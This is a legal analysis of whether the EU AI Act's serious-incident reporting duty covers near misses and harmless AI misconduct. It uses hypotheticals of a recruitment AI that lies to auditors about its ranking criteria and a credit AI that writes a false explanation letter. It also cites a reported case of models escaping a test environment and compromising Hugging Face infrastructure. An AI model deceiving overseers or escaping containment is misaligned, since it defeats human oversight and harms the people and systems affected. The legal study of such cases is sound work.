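# Causation and near misses in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

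## What the Act requires to be reported, by whom and when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 and amended it in the summer of 2026. It bans a few uses of AI, leaves most systems alone, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These either belong to a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I) or serve a listed purpose such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). Once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 73 requires its provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name) to report any "serious incident" to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines that term by harmful results, which makes it awkward to apply when an AI system goes wrong but nobody is harmed.

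Suppose auditors ask a system that ranks job applicants how it ranks them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. The system gives a false answer, listing qualifications and experience when the ranking actually relies on the applicant's postcode. An engineer notices the mismatch before the employer has rejected anyone. Must the provider report this?

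This case is difficult only because the engineer caught the problem before the employer turned anyone away because of their ethnicity or gender. If the employer had already done so, the answer would be fairly easy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates on those grounds as an example of a reportable infringement.

### The definition

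Under Article 3(49), an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) harm to property or to the environment, where that harm is serious.

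A provider therefore has to find an event, a listed outcome, and a causal link between them. The Act does not define "incident" separately, and the draft guidance confirms that nobody has to report a mere incident. The Commission proposes a but-for test for the causal link, which is met if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the event. Outcome (c), the fundamental-rights outcome, is the only one of the four without the word "serious".

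This report uses three further terms that do not appear in Article 3(49). A *near miss* is an event that could have produced a listed outcome but did not, through luck or because someone or something stopped it. *Deceptive conduct* is behaviour by which an AI system gives users, overseers or evaluators a false impression of what it does. The term implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. *Goal-directed conduct* is a series of actions by an AI system towards a result that its user or provider did not authorise. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

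The recruitment system's false answer to the auditors is deceptive conduct whatever happens next. It is also a near miss if the postcode weighting would have screened out applicants from one ethnic group, because the engineer then averted a listed outcome. If the hidden criterion was harmless, the false answer was not a near miss.

### From discovery to report

Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives in full, sets out the procedure. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, in each Member State where the incident occurred. If the provider cannot tell where that was, the Commission's draft substitutes the deployer's place of business. (The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally under its own authority; here, the employer.)

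The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75(1a), under which certain providers now report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models that other products build on. It now also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. So a company that builds a recruitment tool on a model it trained itself reports to the AI Office, while a company that builds the same tool on a model licensed from an unrelated firm normally reports to a national authority.

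The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The phrase "reasonable likelihood" relaxes the standard for the causal link, but on its face it does not cover a case in which the outcome itself did not occur.

Two shorter limits displace the 15 days:

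- After a death, the provider has 10 days at most, and must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause.
- For disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", the limit is two days.

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in several Member States. On the Commission's reading in its draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident, so the words "likely to harm" do not bring near misses under that limit.

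It is not entirely clear when the reporting period starts. Article 73(2) counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which could mean that a provider's period starts before the provider knows about it. The Commission's draft mentions only the provider's awareness when it explains the 15 days.

A provider that does not yet have all the information may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Commission wants providers to do this when an infrastructure disruption is two days old and nobody can yet say whether it is irreversible.

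After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified log files among the alterations to consider. This rule is important for deceptive conduct because the natural response to a system that misdescribes itself is to retrain it at once, which may destroy the evidence of why it did so. But the rule applies only if the provider has a serious incident to report.

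The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the report concerns the fundamental-rights outcome, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

Article 26(5) also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission would read "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A provider that does not respond within 24 hours would count as unreachable.

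The penalty for failing to report an incident depends on who supervises the provider. Article 99(1) lets each Member State set its own penalties, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines, so penalties may differ between countries. The Omnibus is stricter for providers supervised by the AI Office, which can be fined under Article 99(4) for breaching any applicable provision, even one that paragraph does not list. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to enforce its decisions. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a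 system could hurt more than a fine.

### Where only the fundamental-rights outcome remains

For many high-risk systems, providers have to report only one of the four outcomes under the AI Act, the one concerning fundamental rights. Article 73(9) sets this limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The draft guidance applies it to systems in critical infrastructure, where two directives, on the resilience of critical entities and on cybersecurity (NIS2), already require incident reports. The guidance also applies it to financial entities that use AI for credit scoring or insurance pricing, because they report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

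In the Commission's examples, an AI system that uses a stand-in for household income to decide which districts lose power in a shortage would infringe the right to non-discrimination, and the infringement would have to be reported under the Act. A blackout caused by the same system would be reported to the authorities under the older laws.

The draft is not quite consistent on this. Article 73(9) applies only if the provider itself is subject to the other regime, and a software firm that sells a control system to a grid operator may well not be. In one passage, the Commission expects such a provider to treat a customer's NIS2 report as a sign of a serious incident under the AI Act, provided that the AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. But in its passage on NIS2, the Commission states without qualification that only fundamental-rights violations are reportable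 in these sectors. The first passage fits the wording of Article 73(9) better.

Article 73(10) similarly limits reporting for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. Only the fundamental-rights outcome is reportable, and the report goes to an authority that the Member State has chosen for the purpose. The Commission's first example of indirect causation is a system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. Such a system will often be a medical device, in which case Article 73(10) exempts the health harm from the AI Act's reporting duty.

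Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft and marine equipment, which are listed in a separate part of Annex I. The Omnibus moved machinery to that part, and the Commission must now add equivalents of Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The draft guidance predates the Omnibus and still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers.

The Commission's draft names no parallel reporting regime for recruitment systems, so the full list of reportable outcomes appears to apply to them. The fundamental-rights outcome, (c), matters most in recruitment anyway, and it is the only one that must still be reported under every partial exemption. Much of the dispute over harmless misconduct is about how broadly to read outcome (c).

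### What applies in late 2026

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although commentators usually describe the Omnibus as a postponement of the high-risk rules. The amended Article 113, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* page reproduces in full, keeps that date as the general date of application. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and none of the exceptions in Article 113 mentions it.

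Article 73 has nobody to apply to yet, because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6, which is part of the postponed Section 1. Even if a system could be classed as high-risk directly from Annex III, without Article 6, Article 111(2) would still be an obstacle. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. No recruitment system can meet that condition before December 2027. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for Annex III systems, though it does not mention Article 73 specifically.

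Article 111(2) continues to exempt some systems after the delay ends. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the assessment goes by type and model, so a provider that launches a recruitment system in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged stays outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the hypothetical, the launch date therefore has to be settled before causation. A provider that discovers the false answer today has no duty under Article 73 on any reading. Causation begins to matter for systems that enter the market, or change significantly, from December 2027.

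A separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Under Article 55(1)(c), they must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the Omnibus left this duty in place. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face events to the AI Office.

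### Who decides what the words mean

Article 73(7) gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the reporting duty. The Commission missed that deadline. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have followed by late 2026. The draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, and the passage on when a provider must contact its certification body breaks off after a colon.

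Even a finished version would not bind the courts. The law firm Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026) describes the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules as not legally binding but likely to shape how authorities interpret and enforce the law. The same should hold here. A provider that follows the draft has a decent argument to make to its regulator, but no guarantee that a court will accept it. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to it, and it can cancel, reduce or increase the fines that the AI Office imposes under the Omnibus.

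Lawyers and courts interpret EU legislation by its wording, context and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this method to a neighbouring text and adds two general principles: proportionality, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect. In the recruitment system's case, these methods may support different readings. "Leads to" suggests that the result has already occurred. But in its draft guidance, the Commission lists an "early warning system" for spotting potentially harmful patterns as the first purpose of Article 73, and an authority that learns of the false answer only after the rejections have gone out gets little early warning.

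## The case that conduct without harm is outside the duty

On the narrow reading of Article 3(49), a provider has nothing to report until one of the four listed outcomes has happened. If a system misleads its auditors or pursues a result that nobody authorised, the provider may deal with it in-house as long as no listed outcome follows. The case for this reading rests on the verb in the definition, words that the Council of the EU deleted from an earlier draft, and the different wording that EU legislators use when they want near misses reported.

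### The verb

"Leads to" is in the indicative, the ordinary form for stating facts. An engineer who catches a fault before anyone relies on it can truthfully say that it might have led to discrimination, but not that it did. The words "directly or indirectly" allow for a longer chain between the event and the outcome, but the outcome must still occur.

The best linguistic reply is that the English present tense can also state a tendency. Smoking leads to cancer, although many smokers never develop it. Perhaps a hidden postcode weighting "leads to" discrimination in the same sense, because faults of that kind tend to produce it. But a sentence about a tendency needs a kind of thing as its subject, and the subject of Article 3(49) is a single event, "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The reporting article, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*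 (2024), also refers to a single event. The provider must report to the Member States "where that incident occurred" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and a tendency does not occur at a particular place and time.

The Commission's but-for test also applies only to harm that has occurred. In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission allows for probability in two places. It accepts an event that is "likely to be causal", and it would call an infrastructure disruption serious if the disruption might result in an imminent threat to life. But in both cases something has already gone wrong, either a harm whose cause is uncertain or a disruption whose consequences are still unfolding.

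The legal researcher Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, reached the same view before the Act entered into force. He concludes that the legislator defined a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, not as a possible outcome. He finds this odd because the rest of the Act follows a risk-based approach, and risk normally includes things that have not happened yet.

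### How the near-miss words disappeared

The definition was once wider and covered events that had harmed no one. Article 3(44) of the European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (April 2021), defined a serious incident as any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" a listed result. "Might have led" describes a near miss, while "might lead" also covers a danger that nobody has averted yet.

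The Commission's proposal covered near misses only for some kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident listed death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but not breaches of fundamental rights. Those came under the reporting article, then numbered 62, which required providers to report serious incidents and also any malfunctioning that "constitutes a breach" of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. That second duty did not include the word "might", so a malfunctioning that nearly breached someone's rights was not reportable on that ground even under the Commission's original text. This matters for the recruitment system, where discrimination is the only reportable outcome that anyone would expect.

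The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then rewrote the definition. On 29 November 2021, its Slovenian Presidency circulated a first partial compromise, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). This text added "or malfunctioning of an AI system" after "incident" and moved the breach of fundamental-rights obligations into the list of outcomes. The general approach of December 2022, the Council's opening position in negotiations with Parliament, has the structure that is now law. It drops both "might" phrases and defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes (Council of the EU, 2022).

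So the Council removed them at some point between April 2021 and December 2022, but its reason is harder to find. The Presidency's covering note to the November 2021 text doesn't explain the changes to "serious incident", although it explains why the definition of an AI system changed and mentions revised definitions of the regulated companies and of biometric terms.

Belgium commented on this very definition in October and November 2021, and its comments appear in a working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Belgium did not ask for the near-miss words to go. Most of its questions were about widening the definition:

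- It asked whether "serious damage" could include damage to a person's identity and rights. Its example was a system that merges the files of two people, such as twins with the same surname and date of birth, so that one of them loses social security rights and nobody notices for some time.
- It asked whether the property of companies counted, or only that of natural persons.
- It asked for a definition of critical infrastructure, perhaps by reference to the planned directive on the resilience of critical entities.

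Less than four weeks later, the Presidency's compromise contained a definition of critical infrastructure with such a reference, and the new fundamental-rights outcome. Belgium may not have prompted these changes, since 18 governments had sent written comments by then. A second working paper with the same title, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), collects the comments of 17 of them in a table, but the Council has made only part of it public. If a government explained why it wanted near misses excluded, that table would be a natural place to find the explanation.

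Parliament's position of June 2023 appears to have kept both "might" phrases and, unlike the Commission's proposal, applied them to breaches of fundamental rights. If so, Parliament's text made an averted case of discrimination reportable, and Parliament gave this up in the negotiations. If not, Parliament and the Council were both willing to exclude near misses. Either history supports the narrow reading, but the support is stronger if Parliament sought the wording and then gave it up.

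The final Act follows the Council's definition closely but changes the wording of all four outcomes. "Damage" became "harm" in outcomes (a) and (d), "breach" became "infringement" in outcome (c), and disruption of the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure became disruption of its "management or operation" in outcome (b). The Act kept "leads to". Some of these edits look like tidying by the EU's legal linguists, so we should not assume that each one was debated. Still, people read the definition carefully late in the process and did not restore the near-miss words.

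### How other EU laws cover near misses

When EU legislators want reports about harm that has not happened, they have several ways of asking for them.

| Provision | Words of the trigger | Does the harm have to have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, "serious incident" | "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" | No |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23(3)(a) | "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption | No, but the event must already compromise data or services |
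| Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Article 15 | incidents that significantly disrupt essential services or "have the potential to" do so | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(61), "widespread infringement" | "has harmed or is likely to harm" collective interests | No, but someone must already have broken EU law |
| AI Act, Article 3(49), "serious incident" | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Yes, on the narrow reading |

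The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is the most revealing comparison because the Commission evidently took its formula from there. The 2021 proposal uses the same words, apart from the tense of the first verb. The formula already governed medical devices, so its meaning had been considered before the Council kept the part about harm that has occurred and dropped the part about harm that might have occurred or might still occur. The Commission's draft guidance still follows device law in other respects. For example, its list of what counts as serious harm to health comes from guidance on reporting under the device regulations, as a footnote acknowledges.

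An AI system in a hospital might wrongly classify a patient as low risk, but a nurse notices and calls the doctor in time to prevent harm. If the system is a medical device and its error could have killed the patient, the error falls within "might have led", and the manufacturer's reporting duty comes from the device rules. No such rule covers a recruitment system whose fault an engineer catches in time.

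NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, but this only partly supports the claim that it makes near misses reportable. NIS2 defines an incident as an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an incident "capable of causing" severe disruption has already compromised something. For example, if an intruder is inside a hospital's network and could still shut it down, the hospital must report.

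For events that never got that far, NIS2 has a separate term. Article 6(5) defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services "but that was successfully prevented from materialising or did not materialise". Article 30 lets organisations notify near misses voluntarily. So in a law where the EU legislator used the very words "near miss", it did not make reporting compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act draws a similar line for the financial sector. Banks and insurers must report major incidents, and they may report significant cyber threats. (The Commission's draft describes both as compulsory, which is a mistake.)

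The Critical Entities Resilience Directive explicitly requires operators of essential services to report incidents that have the potential to cause a significant disruption, and the first notification is due within 24 hours.

The timing of these laws strengthens the comparison between them. Comparisons between statutes are often weak because different people draft them at different times, without checking each verb against every other law. But NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive both date from 14 December 2022, days after the Council settled its general approach on the AI Act. The officials working on the AI Act also knew the resilience directive, because the next definition in their text, "critical infrastructure", refers to it. They very likely had a model for a near-miss trigger available.

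The drafters were also paying attention to words of probability elsewhere in the same document. Article 5 of the Commission's proposal would have banned certain manipulative AI techniques where the technique "causes or is likely to cause" physical or psychological harm. The Council of the EU changed this to "causes or is reasonably likely to cause", but left no reference to likelihood in the definition of a serious incident.

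An even closer comparison is in the Act itself. Article 3(61), twelve points after the definition of a serious incident, defines a widespread infringement using both "has harmed or is likely to harm" and "has caused, causes or is likely to cause". Anyone who reads "leads to" as already including "is likely to lead to" has to explain why the legislator stated the likelihood in one definition and left it implied in the other.

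### What the Commission does with these triggers in its draft

The Commission's draft guidance implies, through its treatment of other laws, that near misses fall outside Article 73, though it does not say so explicitly. Paragraph 17 cites the NIS2 rule in full, including incidents "capable of causing" severe operational disruption, but its conclusion for the AI Act covers only incidents that *caused* such disruption. If a provider of a high-risk system has reported an incident under NIS2 because it caused severe disruption, the incident should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act, provided that an AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible.

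Paragraph 18 covers a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report. Again, the customer must have reported because the incident had caused severe disruption.

Suppose an AI system that balances load on an electricity grid starts issuing wrong commands, and an operator disconnects it before any district loses power. The faulty commands have compromised the integrity of the control service and could have caused a severe outage, so the grid operator may well have to report the event under NIS2. Paragraphs 17 and 18 do not make it a serious incident under the AI Act, and would not do so even if a district lost power, unless the disruption was irreversible.

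The Commission had just used the "capable" wording, and could have kept it in the next sentence if it thought that capability was enough. It may still have been only giving examples, and its silence on "capable" incidents may leave the matter open.

In paragraph 32, the Commission takes the view that a widespread infringement triggers the two-day limit only if it is also a serious incident. The Act leaves some room for doubt, because Article 73(3) sets that limit for "a widespread infringement or a serious incident" affecting critical infrastructure. The word "or" could suggest that a widespread infringement is reportable even if it is not a serious incident, so that providers would have to report conduct that is only likely to harm people in several countries.

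In paragraph 4 of the draft, the Commission describes the duty in Article 73 as applying to "serious incidents and widespread infringements", as though these were two separate things. This is in tension with paragraph 32, but the text of the Act better supports paragraph 32. Article 73(3) sets a faster deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", which would not normally create a new duty, and the only report that Article 73(1) requires is a report of a serious incident.

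The words "likely to harm" still matter on this reading, because likely harm can shorten the deadline for reporting a serious incident that has already occurred. Suppose a recruitment system has unlawfully excluded applicants in several countries, and wider damage to equal access to work is likely but has not yet happened. The exclusions can be a serious incident under outcome (c), and the likely damage can make them a widespread infringement, in which case the provider has two days to report instead of 15.

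### Whether the deletion proves an intention to exclude

The deletion does not prove outright that conduct without harm is outside the duty, because a deletion with no recorded reason can have several explanations, and some of them would support the opposite reading.

When the Council deleted the "might" phrases, the words it kept did not take on a new meaning. The officials may have thought the phrases unnecessary because near misses were already covered by "directly or indirectly", or by the rule that a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period. But both expressions appeared in the Commission's proposal alongside the "might" phrases, and the Commission would have had little reason to mention near misses separately if either expression had already covered them.

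"Malfunctioning" is a better candidate, because the Council added it to the definition. But under Article 3(49) the malfunctioning, like the incident, has to lead to a listed outcome. The Council may have wanted to replace a vague test of possible harm with a more concrete test of faulty performance, so that a provider would report when its system malfunctioned rather than when an accident was merely conceivable. That would be a sensible design, but the Council did not write the definition that way.

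The Council deleted both "might lead" and "might have led". If it was worried only about speculative risks, it could have deleted just "might lead". Any high-risk system might lead to harm in bad enough circumstances, so a cautious provider could end up reporting every known bug under that phrase. "Might have led" is more manageable because it requires an actual event that came close to causing harm.

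Near misses may also have been dropped as part of a trade. During the same period, the Council added fundamental rights and malfunctioning to the definition. These additions alone would have produced more reports, and dropping near misses would have kept the number down. No document cited here confirms that anyone made this bargain, but if they did, the exclusion was deliberate.

The drafting history shows that near-miss wording was available and was dropped while the text was still with the Council, though it does not reveal why. To include near misses, a court would have to restore words that the legislator had in front of it and left out. Courts do sometimes read EU legislation broadly, but they usually rely on some phrase in the text that can support the broader reading.

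The partial exemption in Article 73(9) does not extend the reporting duty to conduct without harm. The exemption depends on "equivalent" duties in other EU laws, and two of the laws that the Commission accepts, NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, can require a report before harm has occurred. One might argue that Article 73 must be equally wide if those duties are equivalent to it. But a law that requires more reports can substitute for one that requires fewer without widening the duty it replaces. Karathanasis notes that the Act does not explain whether equivalence concerns the procedure or the seriousness of the incidents, but the objection fails on either reading.

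### Early warning against the wording

The more serious challenge to the narrow reading comes from the purpose of the duty. Early warning is first in the Commission's list of purposes in paragraph 2 of the draft guidance, and a near miss is an excellent early warning because it can reveal the same fault as an accident without anyone being harmed. If purpose decides the matter, the narrow reading looks perverse.

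Defenders of the harm requirement can answer that a report of actual harm is also an early warning for everyone the system has not yet harmed. Suppose 500 employers use the same recruitment system, and the first of them rejects a group of applicants because of their ethnicity. A report within 15 days comes too late for those applicants but may protect people who apply to the other 499. The Commission can see the pattern it hopes to see from a handful of such reports.

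The other purposes in paragraph 2 fit actual harm at least as well. The Commission wants reporting to establish accountability, make the operation of high-risk systems more transparent, and let authorities take corrective measures "when incidents occur". In paragraph 25 it adds that the focus on serious incidents filters out events that authorities don't need to act on or even know about, a purpose that runs counter to early warning. The Commission makes this point about fundamental-rights infringements, but it applies even more to near misses, which far outnumber accidents in most industries.

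The preamble to the Council of the EU's general approach also separates possible risks from serious incidents. Under its recital 78, providers need a monitoring system to address "possible risks" from AI systems that continue to learn after release, and they should also have a system for reporting to authorities "any serious incidents resulting from the use" of their AI systems. Recital 155 of the final Act keeps this arrangement and paraphrases a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning "leading to" the outcomes, again without "might". Recitals are not operative law, but they carry more weight than a draft that the Commission never finalised.

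Purpose helps a court choose between meanings that the words can bear. "Indirectly" and "infringement" are both unclear in borderline cases, and an early-warning purpose is a good reason to read either of them broadly. But "leads to" is clear when nothing happened, so purpose cannot extend it to that case. A provider that fails to report can also face a fine, so it should be able to tell from the Act when the duty arises. A company that reads "leads to", checks, and finds that no outcome followed has done what one can reasonably expect of it.

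The argument from purpose is strongest for deceptive conduct. When a system gives auditors a false picture of what it does, any harm is likely to be discovered late, because the people who might have noticed it were looking at the wrong thing. A duty to report only after harm then depends on the information that the deception distorts. This is a real drawback of the narrow reading, and it bears on whether the legislator chose wisely, but the definition still has no words that cover conduct without harm.

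### The recruitment system on the narrow reading

In the case of the recruitment system, the engineer stepped in before the employer had rejected anyone. Nobody died or fell ill, no infrastructure failed and no property was lost. If nobody's rights were infringed either, then no listed outcome occurred and, on the narrow reading, the provider has nothing to report, however alarming the false answer was.

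The provider would still have no duty to report if the engineer could prove that the system was a day away from screening out every applicant from one ethnic group. That would be a near miss, which the Council's text leaves out. The provider would probably not have had to report it even under the Commission's wider 2021 proposal, because the "might" phrases did not extend to fundamental rights.

Suppose that the engineer is on holiday and finds the weighting a week later, after the employer has used the rankings and turned the applicants away. The fault and the false answer are the same, but under the Commission's examples a provider must report this kind of case. Whether the provider must report therefore depends on how quickly somebody noticed. Defenders of the narrow reading have to accept this, and they can, because many legal duties depend on whether harm occurred and not on how badly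 someone behaved.

The verb "leads to" requires that the outcome has happened, but it does not by itself establish when an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations begins. Ranking applicants by a stand-in for their ethnicity may already infringe equal-treatment law before the employer acts on the ranking. If it does, the engineer was too late to prevent the infringement, and the event was not a near miss.

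## The case that conduct which injures no one can still produce a listed outcome

In the recruitment case, the engineer stopped the system before the employer had rejected anyone, so no applicant lost a job. The employer may still have broken equal-treatment law, because conduct can be discrimination under EU law even without a victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors had publicly said that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had come forward.

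The Court's reasoning relied partly on the deterrent effect on potential applicants, which a hidden postcode weighting can't have. But the EU's Race Equality Directive also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking criterion "would put" people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. An employer that has ranked real applicants by postcode has arguably already applied such a criterion, whatever it does with the ranking afterwards. The employer has not applied it if the engineer found the weighting while running test CVs.

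Article 3(49) can be read more widely even if "leads to" requires an outcome that has actually happened. One of the four listed outcomes is a breach of law, and a breach can happen without leaving anyone worse off.

### The wording of the fundamental-rights outcome

Outcomes (a), (b) and (d) require a death, serious harm or a serious disruption. Outcome (c) requires only an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention an injured person or set a minimum severity for the infringement.

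Recital 155, in the text that Springlex (2024) reproduces, also applies "serious" to the damage to health, the disruption, and the damage to property or the environment, but not to the infringements. This is modest evidence that the omission was deliberate, but the recital paraphrases the definition, so an oversight in the definition could have carried over.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, defines both an "AI incident" and a "serious AI incident", and the Commission quotes both definitions in a footnote to its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. A breach of obligations intended to protect fundamental rights counts as an "AI incident", but the breach must be *serious* to count as a "serious AI incident". The Act's definition of a serious incident matches the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident on health, infrastructure and property, but on fundamental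 rights it matches the OECD's definition of an ordinary AI incident.

### A false explanation of a correct decision

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a credit-scoring system that came onto the market in 2028, after the high-risk rules began to apply. The system recommends refusing a woman's application because her debts are too high for her income, and the bank refuses it. The refusal is correct under the bank's lawful criteria. When she asks why, the system drafts a letter giving her short time in her current job as the reason, although this played no part in the score, and the bank sends it. She was never going to get the loan, so assuming she does not act on the letter, the false explanation leaves her no worse off.

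The obvious obligation that someone may have infringed is in Article 86 of the Act, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system, with some exceptions. The person affected may obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The letter is clear, but it replaces the main element with another, so it is hard to see how it could be a meaningful explanation of this decision.

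The person the bank refused may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 even though the refusal was correct. The test is whether she herself considers that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she regards the refusal as a purely financial disappointment, she may have no right to an explanation under the Act.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to a fully automated decision ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually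 applied to the person's data. The letter to the applicant clearly fails that test. If a loan officer made the real decision, Article 15(1)(h) would not apply, but the GDPR's general duty to process personal data fairly and transparently would still cover a false statement about how the bank had used the applicant's data.

The GDPR is also the safer basis for calling this a fundamental-rights matter. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right of access to data about them, and the GDPR puts that right into effect. Article 86 of the Act is a weaker basis. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's original proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems. That proposal already contained the phrase that became outcome (c), so its drafters cannot have had Article 86 in mind.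 General wording can still cover rights added later, but relying on the GDPR avoids the need to argue this.

Software has no legal obligations, so the infringement is the bank's, as the deployer under Article 86 and as the controller under the GDPR. Article 3(49) does not specify whose infringement counts. In the Commission's example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, the employer is the obvious party to have breached equal-treatment law, yet the provider has to report. A software firm that sold the credit-scoring system to the bank could therefore have to report an infringement by its customer. This would be commercially awkward, and the firm would need to judge whether the bank had broken data-protection law.

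The link from the system's conduct to the infringement is short here. The bank forwarded what the system wrote, and would have sent an accurate letter if the draft had been accurate. Had an employee checked the draft against the file and corrected it, there would have been no infringement and the event would have been a near miss. The bank might avoid an infringement even after sending the letter. The GDPR normally allows one month to answer an access request, so a bank that sends a correction in the second week can argue that it complied in time.

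If a false explanation counts as a malfunctioning, this seems to be a serious incident on the words of the Act alone, because the malfunctioning led to an infringement of a data-protection obligation, even though the applicant lost nothing. A false statement leads to such an infringement only if someone has a legal right to the truth. The auditors who received the false answer in the recruitment case had not applied for a job, and the system had not processed their data, so neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's access rules entitled them to an explanation.

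### Whether deception that defeats oversight is enough

A much wider version of the argument would cover the auditors too. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12), to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them (Article 14), and to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). If these requirements are themselves obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", a system that deceives its overseers could produce outcome (c) simply by making oversight fail. Almost any serious deception by a high-risk system would then be reportable.

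The text gives this some support, especially for human oversight. Under Article 14(2), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight aims to "prevent or minimise" certain risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This comes close to stating an intention to protect those rights. The provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and stop the system, all of which is difficult if the system misleads them.

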